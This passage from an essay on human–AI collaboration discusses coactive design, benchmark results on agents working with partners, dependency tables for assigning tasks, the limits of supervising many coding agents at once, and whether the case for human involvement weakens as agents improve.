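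This contradicts the assumption that adding a person always improves the result. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. But the experiments test a narrow kind of cooperation. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) attributes poor results partly to designers who focus on algorithms and interfaces and neglect how the other parts of the arrangement fit together.

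The critics would welcome that diagnosis, but the 2026 analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled separate parts of the task. That sounds more like function allocation than the joint activity the critics favor. The association is exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

People can also contribute without coordinating with the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined people's diagnoses with those of AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and machines made different mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding when to collect independent judgements before the parties communicate. A doctor who has seen the AI's answer may no longer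 give an independent one.

### A partner with no special talent

The case for interdependence holds even if people aren't better than agents at anything. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 397 tasks in areas such as customer service, coding and research, adapted so that the agent would often need something from its partner, such as a fact, a preference or permission to make a change. It compared agents working alone with agents in an equal partnership.

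Working with a partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. GPT-4.1 went from 13% to 67% on research tasks, while the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing because it could not use the help. These models were well behind the best of 2026, and the researchers designed the tasks to need a partner, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much a partner would help in everyday work.

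The "human" in the experiment was simulated by GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 was also the agent, the simulated human had no advantage in intelligence, experience or common sense, and could help only because it had a different role and different information.

More help was not always better. In one version, the partner volunteered information at a fixed moment instead of waiting for questions. On coding and research tasks, GPT-4.1 then solved 27 that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved.

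Real users similarly know what they want the login page for, which customers have complained and whether the company will accept the risk. A more intelligent agent can guess some of this and look up more, but it cannot know a preference the user has not yet formed. The standard experiments in the meta-analyses largely leave out the user's contribution, because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a good answer.

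### Work without a task list

Coactive design's worksheet needs a row for each task, but a designer cannot analyse in advance every job that a user might give a language-model agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites a study of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it as they go.

The designer can still analyse the kinds of dependency that keep coming back. A table for changes to a company's website might begin like this, with colours for an imaginary agent:

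| Required capacity | Agent (performer) | Person (supporter) |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the request is for | Orange | Orange |
| Write the change | Yellow | Yellow |
| Have the authority to publish it | Red | Orange |

These rows apply to a login page, a price list or a job that does not exist yet. The last row stretches the method a little, since coactive design's colours record only whether a party is able to do something, and an agent might be able to publish the page but still need permission. The colours will also go out of date whenever the developer installs a new model, and a yellow cell may turn green for one kind of request and stay yellow for another.

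An agent could fill in the finer detail itself by listing the steps of its plan and marking where it expects to need help. That would be a form of the "teaming intelligence" that Johnson and Vera wanted. But the agent would have to judge its own limits, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* lacked that judgement.

Supervising many agents at once is harder. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* treats this as a separate scale, from one agent on one job to a program that continuously hands out work to agents and calls a person only when something fails. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep six agents busy, because each comes back every 24 minutes. If better agents work for an hour but produce three times as much to review, each needs 12 minutes in every 72, and the limit is still six. The limit rises only if the agents' work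 becomes quicker to check.

The agents also depend on each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and two agents may rewrite the same part of a program in incompatible ways. A designer can group identical agents into one column, but has to add rows for conflicts between them. Using one agent to check another is of limited help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

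### Does the critique matter less as agents improve?

There is a reasonable case that the argument holds. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An agent that rarely makes mistakes needs less supervision, and one that asks sensible questions takes over some of the coordination that designers used to plan. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argued that fully autonomous agents were premature in complex real-world work, but arguments that rest on agents' current weaknesses weaken as models improve.

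However, a more capable agent does more before anyone checks its work. In the 2026 survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they had not written ranked highest. *SWE-chat* found about 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines when people left all the coding to the agent, compared with 0.15 when the two worked together and 0.12 when people worked alone. The projects may have differed, and newer models may do better, but users had less chance to notice these weaknesses when they were not reading the code.

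Developers' wishes support the same conclusion. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted greater reliability. But 59% wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or mistakes that people could undo, none of which reliability guarantees.

How much the critique matters depends on what people have to check. When an agent proves a theorem in a form that a computer can verify, the mathematician only has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. They don't need to follow the agent's work or be able to redirect it halfway. No program can check a login page in that way, because the page also has to satisfy the customers and the company. If the agent has misunderstood what they want, it will build the wrong page however skilled it is.
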